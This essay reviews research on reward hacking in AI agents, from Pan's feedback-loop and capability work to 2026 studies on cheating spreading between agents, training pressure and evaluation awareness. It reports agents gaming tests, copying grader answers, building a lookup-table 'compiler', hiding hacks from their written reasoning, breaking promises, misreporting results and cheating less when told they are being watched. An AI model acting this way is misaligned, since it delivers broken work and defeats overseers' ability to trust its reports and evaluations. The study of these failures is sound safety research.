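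Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the original prompt couldn't be used to tell them apart. The result fits Pan's explanation of the scale experiment fairly well, since Astra exploited the vague instruction and mostly obeyed the precise one, but it fits less well with the idea that prompting can't help. However, the tasks differ, because an agent either uses a chess engine or doesn't, while toxicity comes in degrees and every round of the tweet task pushed towards more of it. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long pointed out that Hoang could try many phrasings and see which worked, while someone using AI for a practical purpose has to get the wording right beforehand.

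### Testing with the loop running

An ordinary benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions and grades each answer once, so it can't detect a problem that builds up over rounds. Pan and colleagues made three recommendations for evaluations:

- Run more cycles of feedback. In the tweet experiment, the rise in toxicity became statistically detectable only after several rounds.
- Simulate more kinds of loop. A developer might stop the tweet-writing model from seeing its own old posts, but when four agents competed and each saw only the previous round's winner, engagement and toxicity rose anyway.
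- Inject unusual observations, such as the failed tool calls in ToolEmu.

Later work supports the first recommendation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. Two models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover the trick, so a one-game test would have missed much of the cheating. Once a model had used the trick, it almost always did so again.

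Reward hacking is easier to measure in programming than in tweets, because hidden tests can measure the true reward. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models false feedback by mixing wrong test cases with correct ones. In one example, a model wrote a correct program, was told it had failed a wrong test, and rewrote the program to pass that test. The new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models, including some of the latest, sometimes abandoned correct programs this way. Training on examples with deliberately wrong feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

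### When the feedback comes from other agents

The competition between four tweet-writers was a small test of agents working in groups and reading each other's output, which has since become common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents, all running on released models with fixed weights. Most of them used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

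Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as returning the expected answer for a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

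Part of this comes from information about the grading. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even with no teammate's example to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Describing the proxy reward was enough to make many agents pursue it against an explicit rule. Agents also learned how to cheat from the record, since most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

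Warnings worked better early, before the record marked a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents who saw both went on to cheat. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but warnings held it to 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents in those networks followed the rule.

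These results extend Pan's case in one respect. Every agent's instructions prohibited cheating, so vague wording can't explain why agents cheated, though it might in the chess test. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

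That exception may depend on the set-up. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They also found that agents could submit a hack without mentioning it in their written reasoning, or while presenting it as a legitimate precaution, even though the same model could recognize the mechanism as a hack. Developers who rely on reading that reasoning could therefore miss such hacks.

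### MACHIAVELLI and the dissertation

Before the feedback-loop paper, Pan studied harmful side effects in a setting closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2023, he and nine co-authors released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which players earn points for achievements, with labels written by GPT-4 for lies, killings, thefts and other harms. On the 30 test games, an agent trained for points earned 35% of those available, compared with 18% for an agent that chose at random, and committed 8% more ethical violations. It was hard to anticipate which harms would appear. Vandalism was 38% above the random level, while spying and trespassing were slightly below it, and the pattern changed from game to game. When GPT-4 played, telling it to behave ethically cut its violations from 90% of the random level to 82%, but also lowered its score from 27% to 25%. The researchers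 had picked the test games because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them, so the figures overstate how much pursuing reward conflicts with avoiding harm in general.

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026) brings these projects together with a method for reading a model's internal states in plain language. In the introduction, Pan writes that the feedback loops in the 2024 work "predated" ones that led to misalignment in the products Grok and Codex, but doesn't describe the loops.

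In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic abuse and praised Hitler on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to an update that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. A statement from the Grok account also cited as a cause instructions to match the tone of a post and "keep it engaging", which led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already drawn out of it in the same thread, including hate speech. Willison (2025) quotes the statement, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes it to the xAI team.

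That closely resembles the tweet-writing agent, which was told to be engaging and had a prompt full of earlier posts. But xAI traced the failure to instructions that people had written, and users were deliberately goading the bot. There is also no sign that Grok was refining its posts based on measured engagement, which the 2024 definition requires. So the episode supports Pan's warning about context and vague objectives more than it supports the specific mechanism.

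The dissertation cites a March 2026 article by OpenAI staff, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, as its source on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Coding agents work in the kind of loop that the ToolEmu experiments imitate, in which a command fails and the agent looks for another way. The citation alone doesn't establish whether that loop caused the misbehaviour or whether the misbehaviour grew worse over rounds.

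Pan also writes that misalignment "worsens as agents gain autonomy". The payment example makes this plausible, because an agent that had to ask before each transfer would have consulted the user before using the second account. But none of the six experiments varied how much an agent could do without permission. The nearest evidence comes from ToolEmu, where the safer prompt included an instruction to report errors to the user, but agents often carried on by themselves.

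## Whether capability, training pressure or weak safeguards drive reward hacking

Researchers have used Pan's 2022 paper more for its simulators and its account of reward hacking than for its claim that the problem grows with capability. Laidlaw et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al., for instance, tested their own remedies in those simulators. Five other papers from 2026 have results that bear on the capability claim, but none cites Pan for it.

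*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) cites Pan's 2022 paper when defining reward hacking as optimizing a proxy for the real goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites it as background, for having "quantified reward overoptimization in RLHF". That describes the work of Gao and colleagues, cited in the same sentence, but Pan's agents learned from handwritten rewards in simulators. Pan doesn't appear in the reference lists of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) or *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

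None of these researchers set out to test Pan's claim, so their evidence is independent of it, but they measure capability and hacking in different ways.

### The case that capable models exploit more

An exploit takes skill to find and carry out. This would explain why only the larger neural networks in the traffic simulation blocked the on-ramp, and why Claude 3 Opus wrote more toxic tweets than its smaller siblings. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found the highest cheating rate it had recorded for any public model on one standard agent set-up.

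Çağatan and Zhao gave language models a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017. Some of the games have both an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which is the true one. In one game, the agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. GPT-4.1-mini earned an observed reward of 10.7 and a hidden reward of 3.6, while the newer GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 and 3.4. This is the pattern Pan describes, but the drop in hidden reward is about the size of the variation between runs.

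They then used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward. After training, the models in a boat-race game stepped back and forth over one rewarded square instead of completing laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0; completing laps would have earned about 50.

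In another game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The successful runs of the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both scores, and the gap between them stayed at roughly 15 points. These experiments show that size didn't prevent reward hacking, but they don't show that it made the hacking worse.

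The explanation also differs from Pan's. In his traffic experiments, large networks found an exploit that smaller ones had missed. Çağatan and Zhao say the models in the gridworlds were competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately, and then stopped looking for a better one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this.

### The case that capable models hack less

A more capable model should also be better at working out what people want and at doing the job honestly. In the boat-race game, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without a description of the goal and earned a hidden reward of 48. A non-reasoning version of the same size earned −9, and it earned only 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

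SpecBench tests this on a larger scale. It gives coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Agents can run a visible set of tests, which checks each feature separately. A hidden set checks the features in combination, as the written specification requires. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

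Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did much better on the hidden tests, so the gaps between their visible and hidden scores were smaller. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

However, most of the gap comes from poor engineering. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, which failed when one query combined several types. One such program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. An honest but weak programmer would leave the same kind of gap, so the trend mainly reflects stronger models writing better software.

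Their clearest exploit came from a strong agent, OpenAI's Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A less skilled model might not have managed this exploit.

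Yao and colleagues offer better evidence that larger models hack less, because they trained models of different sizes in the same way. They trained four versions of Qwen3-VL, which reads images and text, to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and favoured refusals, so a model could raise its score by refusing too often. A much larger model classed 42.6% of outputs as hacking for the 2-billion-parameter model, 19.1% for the 8-billion and 18.3% for the 32-billion.

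Almost all of the improvement came below 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the judge still rated 54.9% of the outputs worse than those from before reinforcement learning. Improving the reward reduced hacking at every size. When the reward also compared answers with a reference, hacking fell to 25.5% in the smallest model and 11.9% in the largest.

Whether larger models did worse also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, models received 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and lost 1 point for anything else. Training with the RLOO algorithm worsened responses to 79.5% of harmless questions at 2 billion parameters and 86.1% at 8 billion. With the DAPO algorithm, that share fell from 78.2% to 73.9% between the same two sizes.

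### The case for training pressure

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including tricks that earn it without doing the intended task. If that is the main cause of reward hacking, two equally capable models could differ greatly in how much they reward hack, depending on how developers trained them.

Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching server logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two commands, whereas the honest method takes about eight. Thaman scored correctness and exploits separately, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

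The main comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, but moved R1-Zero directly to reinforcement learning. The table shows these two and four of the other models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
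| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Capability, at least as these tasks measure it, is a weak predictor of how much a model will hack. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is only about 0.26. R1-Zero solved slightly more tasks than V3 but used exploits about 23 times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, yet only o3 used exploits on the standard tasks.

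The hard tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the shortcuts more often on the hard tasks. This suggests a way to reconcile SpecBench with Pan. A more capable model can solve any given task more easily, so it should cheat less often on that task. But people give more capable models harder tasks, so the overall rate of cheating may stay the same or rise. In SpecBench, too, the worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length.

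### How much safeguards matter

Thaman removed answer files that the agent could copy, moved the grader out of its reach, randomized file names and checked intermediate steps. Together, these measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. Protecting the grader was the most effective single measure and reduced the rate to 3.8% on its own.

Instructions are a weaker safeguard. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks by the security company Dreadnode. With no warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions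 to probing the test's own infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cyber tasks cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Weak safeguards therefore explain much of how often hacking happens. But V3 and R1-Zero behaved very differently in identical environments, so that difference must come from the models.

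### Separating capability from reinforcement learning

Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational because the two models differ in all their later training, not only in reinforcement learning. Comparisons within other companies have a similar problem. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models hacked more than their other models, but they were also more capable. Among Anthropic's models, by contrast, the hacking rate fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for the later and slightly more successful Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence against capability as the cause, but Anthropic's other training may explain the improvement.

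Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided comparing different models by following a single one through training. They measured reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Their method makes the two preferences conflict:

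1. Choose a harmless question of style, such as two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a loop or a one-line "comprehension".
2. Generate thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents stating that the grader prefers comprehensions, and as many stating that users prefer loops.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
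4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so the model can't imitate an AI described in them. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model might recognize that as a test. The conflict between what people and graders prefer matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

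Let p be the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and q the rate when the users do. The gap is

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

If p is 80% and q is 30%, Δ is about 2.2. A positive value means the model's behaviour favours the grader, and zero means it favours neither party. Δ uses logarithms because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it did worse on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from o3's training run, before any safety training. They tested every pair drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law.

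Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, but it changed little in pairs without the grader. If later checkpoints had simply learned more from the documents, the gap should have shifted in all the pairs. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then complete a task that required the tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. It broke its promise 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

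The model's size stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the change. Reinforcement learning can, but it also made the model more capable, and a more capable model may understand graders better. Højmark and colleagues checked several explanations of this kind and found none adequate. Their result also fits Pan's broader claim, since optimization power in the 2022 paper includes training steps. The result fits less well with the idea that larger models hack more regardless of training, and Gao and colleagues had also found no sign of this.

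The evidence so far favours training pressure over capability alone. In the gridworlds, reinforcement learning produced the gap between observed and hidden reward at every model size. However, those models were so weak before this training that they may have been unable to exploit anything. Some capability is probably necessary, and training influences whether the model uses it to hack.

These results don't show that all reinforcement learning has the same effect. The o3 result comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks, and reward-seeking may not lead to hacking if the grader is good. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with tests the models could edit. Similar training can evidently produce very different tendencies. In the style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points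 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Low cheating rates and test recognition

In December 2026, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, under the question "The end of reward hacking?"

That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Pan's claim, because a company's newest models are usually its most capable. It could mean that developers have trained these models to respect what users want. But a model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it would also appear to cheat less.

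A small experiment suggests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

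This could distort a benchmark. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it thinks a task is real and 7% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, its measured cheating rate will be 9.7%, less than a third of its rate in real use.

A more innocent explanation is that a line about measuring behaviour may tell the model that the method matters as well as the result, much as Hoang's clearer wording stopped GPT-6 Astra from using a chess engine. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which may be a real improvement, although Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognized the honeypot on its own. The test used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the work "very tentative".

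Two further observations in the post make the low scores less reassuring. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice at first thought some of the runs marked as cheating were grading errors, but Fable had misreported the numbers its own code used. Fable also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary coding task. peralice had the impression that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, so the improvement may be limited to obvious traps.

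Anthropic found that awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

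Test recognition probably accounts for part of Fable 5.2's low cheating rate, but nobody has measured how much. A lower cheating rate in OpenAI's newest models could likewise reflect better alignment, better test recognition or both. Højmark and colleagues saw an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user. A low rate alone is also weak evidence of alignment, since their late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% or 87% of the time depending on what it believed the grader wanted.
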